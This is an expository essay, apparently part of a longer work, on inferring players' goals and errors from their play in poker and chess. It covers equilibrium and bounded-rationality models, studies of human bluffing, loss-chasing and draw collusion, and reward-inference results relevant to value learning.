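Mistakes in poker are hard to define, even though results are easy to count in chips. A call that loses may have been right on average, because the player couldn't see the opponent's cards. Good players also choose some of their actions at random. And a bluff that makes money against a cautious opponent loses money against one who always calls.

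### A betting game with four cards

Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, studied a game small enough to work out by hand. The deck has one ace and three kings, and each of two players gets one card. The first player puts 1 chip in the pot and the second puts in 2. The first player then either folds, giving up the pot, or bets 3 more chips. After a bet, the second player either folds or calls by adding 2 chips. If the second player calls, an ace wins the pot of 8 chips, and two kings split it.

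A player with an ace should always bet or call, so the interesting decisions involve kings. Let b be the probability that the first player bets with a king, which is a bluff, and c the probability that the second player calls with one. One time in three, the bluffer's opponent holds the ace and the bluffer loses 3 chips. Otherwise the bluff gains 3 chips if the opponent folds and 1 if the opponent calls. Compared with folding, a bluff therefore gains 1 − 4c/3 chips on average. By a similar calculation, the average gain from calling with a king instead of folding is (4b − 2)/(2b + 1) chips.

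The first gain is zero when c is 3/4, and the second is zero when b is 1/2. At those rates neither player can do better by changing, so this is the game's equilibrium. The first player then wins an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand. The table shows what happens to a first player who treats kings differently.

| With a king, the first player | Result against an equilibrium opponent | Against someone who always calls | Against the most damaging opponent |
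|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | +1/8 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Bluffs half the time | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| Always bluffs | +1/8 | 0 | 0 |

A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its result falls below the equilibrium value when the opponent plays the most damaging reply. It is 3/8 of a chip for the player who never bluffs, zero for the equilibrium player and 1/8 for the player who always bluffs. Another measure is how much less a strategy earns than the *best response*, the strategy that would earn most against the actual opponent. Against someone who always calls, the best response is never to bluff. The player who never bluffs therefore gives up nothing, despite being the most exploitable player in the table, and the equilibrium player gives up 1/8 of a chip per hand.

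The results against an equilibrium opponent are all the same, so a solver that values each action by assuming equilibrium play would find nothing wrong with a player who never bluffs. Any single fold is fine, and the weakness lies in how often the player folds, which an observer can see only over many hands. Even then, some of the evidence is hidden. In equilibrium, 60 per cent of the first player's bets are bluffs, but an observer does not see the bettor's card when the opponent folds.

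Departing from equilibrium play can win more in larger games too. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to adapt to its opponent by reading the record of earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified game with six cards, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against a set of weak opponents (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes). The same program won only about 0.54 when the researchers hid the record from it, and equilibrium play won even less. The opponents followed fixed scripts, so they could not notice and exploit the program's habits, as people might.

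### Which kinds of poker have a solution

In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, presented a near-perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about 319 trillion decision points. An opponent who always made the most damaging reply would win, on average, just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because even a lifetime of such play, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, would not be enough to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the strategy was imperfect.

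Researchers have solved small poker games such as Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and Rhode Island hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, programs such as Libratus play an approximate equilibrium and have beaten top professionals. In two-player games, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average once the players have taken turns in each position. This guarantee does not apply to the many online tables with more than two players.

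### An equilibrium of players who make mistakes

Applying the Boltzmann model to poker requires one change, because the value of a bluff depends on how often opponents call, including when they shouldn't. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player errs in the Boltzmann way, and the values behind each player's choices take account of the other's errors. In the four-card game, assuming that nobody misplays an ace, the two probabilities are

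b = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (1 − 4c/3))),

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (4b − 2)/(2b + 1))).

Each formula contains the other player's probability, so the two must be solved together. When β is 0, both players choose at random. When β is 5, the first player bluffs about 59 per cent of the time and the second calls about 70 per cent. As β grows, the rates approach the ordinary equilibrium of 50 and 75 per cent. At β = 5 the second player folds too many kings, which makes bluffing slightly profitable, so the extra bluffing isn't simply noise.

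### Working backwards from play to payoffs

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, used quantal response equilibrium to infer unknown features of a game from the way people play it. Their program starts with a guess at those features, solves for the equilibrium and calculates how probable it makes the recorded actions. It then adjusts the guess slightly to make them more probable, and repeats. Because quantal response equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs, the program can calculate how each probability responds to each payoff. Ordinary equilibrium would not work here, because it can change abruptly when the payoffs change only slightly.

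The payoffs are often impossible to identify. A game with ten actions per player has 100 payoffs, but its equilibrium contains only 18 independent probabilities, so infinitely many sets of payoffs would produce the same play. Ling and colleagues get round this by describing the payoffs with a few unknown numbers.

In Ling and colleagues' poker experiment, two players each get one of four cards, put in 10 chips and can bet 10 more. Some cards are likelier than others. The program was given the payoffs and estimated the card probabilities from the betting, and its estimates improved with more hands. Counting the cards would be simpler, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, but their method could also estimate what players believe about the deck, and those beliefs might be wrong.

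The program did infer payoffs in two other games, rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes and a security game. In the security game, it inferred how much two targets were worth from how a defender guarded them. When the rock-paper-scissors data grew from 2,000 to 5,000 examples, the predicted strategies improved considerably but the inferred payoffs did not, even though the program had exactly the right error model.

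The program had the right model of the players because no people took part. Ling and colleagues generated all the actions from a quantal response equilibrium with β at 1, then gave the program that same assumption. If the players' β were really 2, the inferred payoffs would be twice as large as the true ones. In the poker experiment, where the payoffs were fixed, the program could explain unexpected play only by changing its estimate of the deck.

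A year later, the same researchers relaxed the assumption in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019), writing that their earlier error model "severely limits the space of player strategies". Their new model lets β differ between players and between stages of a game. They give the example of a strong and a weak player at a symmetric version of rock-paper-scissors. The two will choose differently, and no change to the prizes that keeps the game symmetric can reproduce that difference. A program that assumed equal skill would either attribute the difference to the wrong cause or fail to explain it.

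They tested the new model on one-card poker, again with simulated players, and this time the program estimated how reliably the players chose at each stage. The human data came from a one-player guessing game. Four cards lie face down in two rows, and the player guesses which row has the larger total. A correct guess earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 50. Before guessing, the player can spend points to turn cards over. The average −ln p penalty was 1.42 per game, compared with 1.83 for random guessing, and information about age and education barely reduced it. People chose much more reliably as they saw more cards.

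This tested only the error model, because Ling and colleagues assumed that the players' goal was to score points. A player who guessed early out of impatience would appear less rational at that stage. In both papers, they ran no experiments that tried to learn the payoffs and the players' reliability together.

Mistakes can help with inference if the error model is right. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, studied games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. A perfectly rational player never chooses an action that is always worse than another, so an observer can't tell whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. A player whose errors follow the Boltzmann model sometimes chooses it, and the observer can infer from the frequency how much worse it is. Wu and colleagues proved that if the first player has m actions, an observer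 can recover every payoff difference that affects the responses from the other player's response probabilities to m suitable strategies. The proof assumes that the observer knows β, and the experiments used artificial games.

### How people played the four-card game

Van Essen and Wooders had people play their game for money. They recruited 34 students who played poker online and averaged more than four years' poker experience, and 42 students with none. Each person played up to 200 hands against one opponent. At the end, a player holding k of the 200 chips had a k/200 chance of winning $50. Since everyone finished with either $50 or nothing, cautious and adventurous players had the same reason to maximise their chips. In standard theory, this rules out attitudes to risk as an explanation.

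| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Poker players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Novices, hands 1–100 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Novices, hands 101–200 | 65.3% | 77.0% |

On average, the novices soon played like the poker players, but both groups kept bluffing far above the equilibrium rate. Individuals also differed a lot. Three novices bluffed every time, and four always called.

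Quantal response equilibrium does not explain these averages. Whatever the value of β, it predicts bluffing at most about 60 per cent of the time and calling at most 75 per cent. To fit the data, a program like the one in Ling and colleagues' first paper would have to infer a different payoff. Van Essen and Wooders calculated that bluffing 65 per cent of the time would be an equilibrium if calling against an ace felt like losing an extra 0.6 chips, or about 15 cents. They considered an extra loss of that size too large to be plausible.

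They also ruled out a "joy of betting", because in equilibrium it would change how often the second player calls, not how often the first player bluffs. If every bet gave the first player pleasure worth 0.1 chips, the rate of bluffing would stay at 50 per cent, but the rate of calling would rise from 75 to 82.5 per cent, the rate needed to stop the first player from bluffing every time. Inferring a player's preferences from that player's own behaviour can therefore be misleading.

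But this argument holds only if opponents have fully adjusted to each other, and these players probably hadn't. At the poker players' overall calling rate of 74.3 per cent, a bluff was worth about 0.01 chips more than a fold. Bluffing too often cost them practically nothing, so a very slight taste for betting could explain it. Folding kings was their most expensive mistake, even though they called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate. Against opponents who bluffed 65.6 per cent of the time, calling was worth about 0.27 chips (7 cents) more than folding, yet the poker players folded a quarter of the time. These are averages over all pairs, so some players will have had good reasons to fold.

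Habit is another possibility. Sixteen of the poker players supplied records of their online games, and those who entered more pots online also tended to bluff more in the experiment (a rank correlation of 0.49). The equilibrium was the same for all of them, so they seem to have played in their usual style. It is unclear from the records whether that style began as a taste for action or as a strategy that worked online.

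### What players want from a gamble

In real games, players stake money directly, so their attitudes to risk matter again, as do their reasons for playing. In a large set of online games analysed below, the average player lost about 9 cents a hand, because the site takes a share of each pot. If money were the whole goal, playing at all would be a mistake for most of these people. Some may overrate their ability, but others may be paying for entertainment.

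Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players usually change their style after a big pot, and play less cautiously after a big loss. They connect this to the *break-even hypothesis* of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people who are behind take risks they would otherwise refuse for a chance to get back to even. Eil and Lien (2014) found similar behaviour when players were losing within a session. They compared different ways of dividing play into sessions and concluded that a break of one or two hours was about enough to reset the *reference point*, the starting point from which a player counts gains and losses.

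Looser play after a loss could be an error, if the player believes that good cards are due, or a preference, if the player cares more about getting back to even than about the average result. It could also be good poker, because opponents who have just seen someone lose a big pot may expect reckless play and call more often, which makes it profitable to bet more on strong hands. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2022), in *Skewness Preferences*, point out that ordinary poker decisions depend on what players expect of their opponents, and researchers can't observe those expectations.

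They avoided the problem by studying a decision in which the opponent no longer matters. When two players on PokerStars have no betting left, they turn over their cards and the screen shows each player's chance of winning. Each can play out the hand or cash out for 99 per cent of its average value. In one example, the pot is $2.79 and the underdog has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so the underdog can take $0.55 for certain and the favourite can take $2.21. The underdog's gamble is *right-skewed*, with a small chance of a large gain, and the favourite's is *left-skewed*, with a small chance of a large loss. Both gambles have the same variance, the usual measure of risk.

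Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues collected 4,450,585 of these choices by 83,219 players of Omaha, a relative of Texas hold'em. Favourites cashed out 20.0 per cent of the time and underdogs 14.2 per cent. After adjusting for the gamble's variance and average value, a one-standard-deviation increase in skewness lowered the cash-out rate by 2.3 percentage points. Variance made almost no difference.

This looks more like a preference than a mistake. The odds are on the screen, there is no opponent to outwit, and cashing out costs only 1 per cent, a reasonable price for certainty. The effect was also larger among experienced players (3.3 points) than among the rest (1.3), which would be surprising if it came from misunderstanding the gamble. But among the experienced players, it was about 4.9 points for those who lost money overall and only 1.0 for those who won. Winning players may care more about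 money and less about excitement, or they may be better at resisting a bad habit.

It is also unclear whether these players like long shots or want to break even. In a two-player pot, each side has usually put in about half. An underdog who accepts $0.55 from a $2.79 pot therefore locks in a loss on the hand, while a favourite who accepts $2.21 locks in a gain. Players who want to break even would gamble as underdogs and cash out as favourites, even if they did not particularly like long shots. Comparing underdogs who had put different amounts into pots of the same size would help separate the two motives.

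*Chasing* losses means playing on to try to win them back. In *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (2023, revised 2025), Lambrecht looked for it in two-player PokerStars tournaments from the winter of 2016–17. Each match ends when one player has all the chips, and the next is usually against somebody new, so a weak opponent is no reason to keep playing. Lambrecht took the most active 1 per cent of players in three formats and treated matches less than an hour apart as one session. The table shows how many players were significantly more likely to stop when ahead, as chasers would be, and how many were significantly more likely to stop when behind.

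| Format and entry fee | Players | Stop more when ahead | Stop more when behind | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $3.50 | 148 | 18.2% | 11.5% | 70.3% |
| Fast, $3.50 | 383 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 81.2% |
| Fast, $60 | 92 | 13.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |

The test would wrongly classify only about 1 per cent of players by chance, so both patterns are real, but most players showed neither. The chasers were more skilled than the others and won more of their matches overall, but when they were behind, their odds of winning were about 4 per cent lower than their overall record would suggest. That matters because profit margins are thin. Somebody who wins 53 per cent of matches and pays a 2 per cent fee would drop to about 52 per cent and lose almost half of their expected profit. Lambrecht puts the reduction in expected profit at roughly 30 to 50 per cent. The effect was no longer statistically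 significant when sessions could include breaks of up to two hours. The analysis also did not adjust for the opponent's strength, so some chasers may simply have accepted harder matches.

Continuing while behind is not necessarily a mistake for these players. Someone who profits on the average match earns more by playing another, whatever the score so far, so stopping when ahead gives up money. Lambrecht suggests that the players may have an income target for the session, or may want to keep believing that they are winning players. Either could be a real preference. The decline in their play is harder to explain this way, since playing worse doesn't help anyone break even. But a player might know about the decline and accept it for a chance to finish ahead. Researchers could test this by showing chasers their own results from playing while behind and seeing whether they then stop earlier.

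## When a mistake looks like a different goal

The poker players who chase their losses may be making a mistake, or they may care about finishing a session ahead, and their results fit both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that more data cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to split that policy into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases and is the most general kind of error model. A pair fits if p(R) is the known policy.

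Without further assumptions, every reward function R fits a person's behavior, because a planner could return the known policy whatever R is. The ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards preserves the order of a player's preferences, but here even the order is undetermined. Watching the person in new tasks doesn't help, because the planner's output there could also be unrelated to the goal.

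### Three explanations of one player

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs that anyone can build from a policy. Applied to Ding, they look like this.

| Explanation | What a move is worth to him | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled player who wants exactly these moves | 1 for the move he would play, 0 for any other | Takes the most valuable move | Nothing, since he makes no mistakes |
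| A perverse player who wants the opposite | −1 for the move he would play, 0 for any other | Takes the least valuable move | Stopping him from playing it |
| A player who wants nothing | 0 for every move | Plays these moves whatever the goal | Nothing, since no result is better than another |

All three predict the rook exchange in Singapore, along with every other move he would play.

The three odd explanations seem contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Each explanation pairs a planner p with a reward R, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. If a pair fits the policy, its program can generate the policy with one short extra instruction, "apply p to R", so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three explanations consist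 of the policy plus a few lines, so they are close to this minimum.

A preference for simple explanations also does little to rule out a reversed version of the sensible one. A player who wants to lose, but always picks the worst move for losing, makes the same moves as a player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning. The first description is barely more complex, since it only adds a minus sign to the goal and another to the rule for choosing moves.

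The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture, is that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. They argue that a faithful account of somebody's irrationality has to give the strength of each bias in each situation. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and one person's view can change from day to day, so these details do not seem to follow from the policy alone.

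### How well the argument applies to chess

An explanation whose length is "close to the minimum" can still be much less plausible than the shortest one. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's plausibility, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less plausible. The shortest description of a simple chess program is probably something like "look three moves ahead, count the pieces, try to win". The three odd explanations would have to include all of that and add something. Simplicity therefore favours the true explanation here, although the size of the advantage depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge.

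Human players are harder to judge. If the shortest description of their moves also includes the goal of winning, the sensible explanation adds no length. Nobody has that shortest description, so the conjecture remains open even for chess. The two minus signs are a problem in either case, because they add very little length and reverse the goal.

An observer may also have information beyond a player's policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds two kings at poker and has a full house. Only one of her opponent Bob's 990 possible hands beats her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, so looking inside her head could show which goal she has,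 if we knew how to interpret what we found. We could also watch her when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets people this way already relies on *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

The assumptions can be quite weak. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows for a perverse player, who always picks the worst move for their goal, so the researchers also assume either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer knows the goal in some of the tasks. In chess, we know the goal in most games if we grant that players uswant to win them, and a perverse player would have lost those games.

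### What a draw is worth today

The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't say how far apart the three are for a particular player on a particular day. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let d be the value of a draw. Suppose a player can agree to a draw now or play on, with a chance w of winning and a chance l of losing. Playing on is worth w + (1 − w − l) × d, which is more than d whenever

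d < w / (w + l).

A player who would have a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing by playing on should take a draw if it is worth more than about 0.43 of a win to them. At the standard value of 0.5, playing on is a mistake that lowers the expected score by 0.05. But a draw is worth 0 to a player who must win today's game to take the tournament, so that player should play on.

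We can therefore infer from a refusal that d is below 0.43, but only if the player judges the chances correctly. An optimist who swaps the two chances would refuse the draw for any d up to 0.57. We can't tell from this one decision whether the player is overconfident or places a low value on draws.

Changes in tournament scoring offer a way round this, because the organisers announce what a draw is worth. Under the Bilbao rule a win earns three points and a draw one, so d falls to a third and playing on becomes correct in the example. Parinduri, Lee and Tiong (2019), in *The effects of bigger rewards in individual tournaments*, compared the same pairs of players under both systems. The Bilbao rule made games 33 per cent more decisive, and players went on for longer and avoided drawish openings. Because the players were the same, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain these results.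 Events that adopt the Bilbao rule may differ in other ways, such as their prizes, but play changed in the direction expected from the lower d.

Players' appetite for risk varies even when the scoring stays the same. In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul studied more than a billion online chess games and added a measure of how risky each move is. Risk in chess comes from not knowing how the opponent will reply. A quiet move might leave an expected score of 0.5 after any likely reply, while a sharp one leaves 0.9 if the opponent misses the defence and 0.1 if they find it. If those two replies are equally likely, both moves are equally good on average, so habitually choosing the sharp one is not an error by that standard.

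Holdaway and Vul found that players took different risks depending on the state of the game and the opponent, and that experts and novices adapted to their opponents differently. This need not mean that their goals changed. Someone who is losing to a stronger player may have the best chance in a complicated position, even if they only want the highest expected score.

The reverse pattern, playing to avoid defeat, is equally ambiguous. In *Do Not Fear Your Opponent*, Fernandez Slezak and Sigman find that players do this more against stronger opponents, and they call the shift suboptimal. That is true for a player who values a draw at half a point, but an amateur who would be delighted to draw with a master may be choosing well. In *Risk taking in adversarial situations*, Chassy and Gobet looked at 667,599 games by experts from 11 civilizations, by their classification, and found that some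 groups were readier to settle for a draw than others. That could reflect what the players wanted or what their trainers taught them.

### Did Soviet players arrange their draws?

In 1952 five Soviet grandmasters took the first five places in a world championship qualifier at Saltsjöbaden in Sweden. According to *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a blog about world championship history, all ten games between them were draws, and nine of the ten lasted 22 moves or fewer. If half of such games normally ended in draws, all ten would be drawn in about one tournament in a thousand. An engine would find little wrong with the moves, because agreeing to a draw after fifteen sound moves is not a mistake. The easy draws helped in later games by keeping the leading contenders fresh for their other opponents, as WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) explains.

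Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, looked for a purpose by comparing international tournaments with Soviet national championships, where an alliance against foreigners would have been pointless because none competed. They concluded that the results fit arranged draws but not honest competition. Soviet players also won all five of the period's Candidates tournaments, which chose the challenger for the world title. In Moul and Nye's simulations, such a sweep had a 60 per cent chance with collusion and a 25 per cent chance without it. On its own, the sweep is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds of collusion by only 2.4.

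*Calculating Collusion* questions the ratings used in the simulations, because Soviet and Western players rarely met and a rating of 2700 may have represented a different strength in each group. The ratings put the Swede Gideon Stahlberg within two points of David Bronstein before the 1953 Candidates tournament, where Bronstein tied for second and Stahlberg finished last. If Western players were generally overrated, a Soviet sweep was more likely without collusion than the simulations imply. This problem should have less effect on the comparison of Soviet players at home and abroad, which depends less on how the two groups compare.

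The players may not have arranged these draws. ChessBase's *Chess, football and the Bilbao Rule* points out that the standings can make it best for both opponents to play not to lose. With five qualifying places available, two Soviet players near the top might each have been glad of a draw and a rest. Comparing their games with those from a national championship doesn't fully control for this, because the stakes are different. But whether or not the draws were arranged, a quick draw was worth more to these players than the standard half-point, and a program that assumed the standard value would misread their games.

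### Losing on purpose

A player who loses deliberately ranks the possible results in reverse, with a loss as the best and a win as the worst. Players call this *sandbagging*. According to Chess.com's help page *What is a Sandbagger?*, the usual aim is to get a lower rating and then win prizes in events for weaker players.

In July 2025 FIDE's ethics commission banned Li Haoyu, a former child prodigy from China, for six months. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging* that Li lost 13 games in a row at two tournaments in August 2024 and his rating fell from 2372 to 1979 within a year. Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) reprints the decision. At the second tournament only two of his opponents had higher ratings than he did, and he lost with plenty of time left on his clock. Li answered that he moved quickly to pressure his opponents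 and that, like anyone, he sometimes played poorly.

Two of the three panel members concluded that he had lost intentionally. The third, Khaled Arfa, would have acquitted him because the player had been away from competitive chess for ten years and the claims about his motive were speculation. Regan had also sent a report, in which he described the play as markedly weak. The panel set the report aside, and Arfa pointed to Regan's warning that he had not validated his model for extremely weak play.

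The 13 losses look less suspicious if Li had become much weaker by then. Against opponents of equal strength, an honest player has at most a 1 in 8,192 chance of losing 13 games in a row. If Li had become 400 points weaker than his opponents, the chance is between 7 and 29 per cent by the Elo formula, depending on how often such a player draws. He had already scored only 3.5 out of 9 in 2023 against players rated 400 to 500 points below him, which could have been a real decline or an earlier stage of the same scheme. But when he returned from his long break in 2022, he beat a grandmaster rated 2575, so rust doesn't obviously explain a collapse two years later.

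### Signs of purpose and signs of error

The difficulty of a position should help to separate honest mistakes from deliberate losses. Suppose a player who is trying to win blunders on 1 per cent of easy moves and 30 per cent of hard ones, while a player who is trying to lose blunders on 20 and 40 per cent. Each blunder in an easy position then multiplies the odds of a deliberate loss by 20, but each blunder in a hard position multiplies them by only 1.3. Errors that become more common as positions get harder suggest an honest player. However, the observer needs to measure how hard positions are for people, and the test would still give misleading results in the endings where stronger players blunder more often.

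Thinking time should also help distinguish a mistake from a different goal. If extra time raises β in the Boltzmann model, the move that best serves the player's own goal becomes more common, so mistakes should become rarer with more time but deliberate concessions should not. Someone other than the player has to set the time limit, because people think longest about hard moves, which they tend to get wrong. Even then, the test can fail. When Van Opheusden and colleagues gave their four-in-a-row players more time, the players did not play any better.

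The time a player spends on a move can also suggest whether he is trying. Russek et al. (2025) found that online chess players think longer when there is more to gain from thinking. According to *Science of Chess*, they measured that gain by comparing the move Stockfish chose after a search to depth 1 with the move it chose after a search to depth 15, using the deeper search to calculate how much better the second move was. A player who moves instantly when the difference is large may not be trying, or he may be using speed as a weapon, as Li said of himself.

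Both tests assume that people serve their own goals better when a task is easier or when they have longer to think. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it excludes the perverse player. Most people would readily accept it.

Results can also be too regular. Honest players of similar strength win some, lose some and draw some, so ten draws out of ten or 13 straight losses need an explanation. But the observer should decide in advance which patterns count, because a match contains so many possible patterns that a determined reader will usually find a striking one. Segal (2007) investigated Bobby Fischer's claim that the 1985 world championship match was fixed. The only concrete basis published for that claim was a run of particular moves.

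A careful impostor could get past all of these tests. He could throw games only in difficult positions, think for a normal length of time before each deliberate mistake, and win now and then. If he made the typical mistakes of players rated 300 points below him, and made them as often as they do, his moves would be statistically indistinguishable from those of an honest player at that level.

He could also hide small losses in luck. If a third of games between equals end in draws, a player's total score over 100 games has a standard deviation of about four points, so deliberately losing five points would hardly show. Losing 50 points on purpose over 1,000 games would stand out, at almost four standard deviations, but it would look like a decline in strength. To prove intent, investigators would need evidence from outside those games, such as messages, payments or a sudden return to form when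 prize money is at stake.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn the planner from data, so that nobody would have to guess which biases a person has. They simulated 12 agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a short way ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. Half of the agents also chose their moves with Boltzmann noise.

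A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning a policy. One method trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. Another method, which had no known rewards, started with a network that imitated perfect planning, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the agent's behaviour. The score was the share of the available true reward that someone would earn by pursuing the inferred goal perfectly.

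Averaged over the 12 agents, the two methods that learned the biases did better, scoring 89.5 and 86.4 per cent. Networks that assumed perfect planning scored 67.0 per cent, and those that assumed Boltzmann noise scored 79.7 per cent. But the results for the agent that planned perfectly show that prediction has little to do with finding the goal.

| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted on new maps |
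|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from perfect planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best inferred an almost worthless goal, while the one that predicted worst came closest to the true goal. Several actions are often equally good on these maps, which lowers the accuracies and makes them harder to interpret. Still, the bottom row looks like an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With no assumption about how well the agent plans, the network could fit the behaviour under almost any rewards.

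Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. That is true of the agents without random noise, but for the six noisy agents, the exact calculation earned only about 48 per cent on average, compared with 92 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. Human players are noisy, so the learned planner may be more useful than the researchers concluded. But no humans took part, and the researchers chose the agents' biases.

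Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything and assuming everything. Some later work fits that description. With their search budgets, for example, Jacob and colleagues assume a type of error and learn its size from data. Chan, Critch and Dragan add, in *Human irrationality* (2021), that a bias can make a goal easier to infer. In their example, a rational agent near a hole moves away from the hole whatever its goal is. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward is larger.

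The better of Shah's two methods needs known rewards, which chess could supply. A program could study ordinary tournament games to learn how people plan, assuming that a draw is worth half a win. Researchers could then give it games played under the Bilbao rule, without mentioning the rule, and see whether it infers that a draw is worth a third of a win. Nobody seems to have tried this.

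## How far a wrong error model distorts the inferred goal

An invented example shows how a reasonable error model can lead to a badly wrong goal. A chess player keeps reaching positions where he can either force a draw or play for a win that is hard to see. A win is worth 1 to him, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. He misses the win and takes the draw 40 per cent of the time. An observer knows what a win and a loss are worth to him and wants to infer d, the value of a draw. She assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 5, which makes the odds of choosing the win e^(5 × (1 − d)) to 1. The recorded odds are 60 to 40, so she calculates

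d = 1 − ln(0.6/0.4)/5 ≈ 0.92.

She concludes that he likes a draw almost as much as a win. With d at 0.92, her model predicts his choices in these positions perfectly, so she can't detect the error from the record. More games would only make her more confident. After 1,000 such positions, her margin of error would be less than 0.03, but her estimate would still be wrong by 0.42.

The observer's mistake leads her to predict wrongly when the player faces a different choice. Suppose he can take a draw or enter a line that he can plainly see wins 70 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. The line is worth 0.7 to him and the draw 0.5. The observer thinks the draw is worth 0.92 to him, so she predicts that he will take it about 75 per cent of the time. If he follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5 when his options are clear, he will refuse it 73 per cent of the time. An adviser who relied on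 her estimate would tell him to take the draw, which is worth 0.2 of a win less to him than the line.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the goal

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how the error in an inferred goal depends on the error in the model. It measures the model's error by its *divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's choices. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right. In the missed-win example, the Boltzmann model with the true d predicts draws 7.6 per cent of the time, the true rate is 40 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.41.

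Hong and colleagues' instability theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. They prove that for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there could be a person whose goal the observer gets badly wrong. That person would stay within the limit in every situation and under every goal, and each recorded action would be the one they were most likely to take. The theorem states that the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate goals. That bound looks slightly too strong, because a goal inferred in the middle of a range can't be more than half the range from the truth. But the proof does support an error of half the range, no matter how good the model is.

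The person in the proof behaves exactly as the observer assumes under every goal except his real one. Under that goal, he strongly favours tiny intervals around the actions in the record. These intervals are so narrow that he would almost never land in one, which keeps the divergence small, but every recorded action happens to lie in one. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and his goal determines whether low or high numbers are better. He wants low numbers but gives a tiny region around 1 a billion times its normal weight. An observer who sees him pick 1 infers that he wants high numbers.

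Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it can't happen in this way in chess. A chess player chooses from a list of separate moves, so there are no narrow intervals between them where a strong preference could go undetected. If the divergence in a position is below 0.0002, every move's true probability is within one percentage point of the assumed one.

### When a better model gives a better goal

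Their stability theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually meets, under his actual goal. If the bound holds, improving the error model steadily lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred goal can be.

The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If the logarithm of a move's probability is plotted against d, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. This rules out a move that becomes less popular as d rises and then more popular again.

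The argument for the bound assumes unlimited data. The observer picks the goal that gives the recorded moves the highest average log-probability under her model. A wrong goal can beat the true one by no more than the divergence, because no predictions do better on average than the true probabilities. If the curve bends by at least c, and the true goal is at distance x from the best-fitting one, the true goal scores at least cx²/2 worse. So cx²/2 can't exceed the divergence, which gives the bound.

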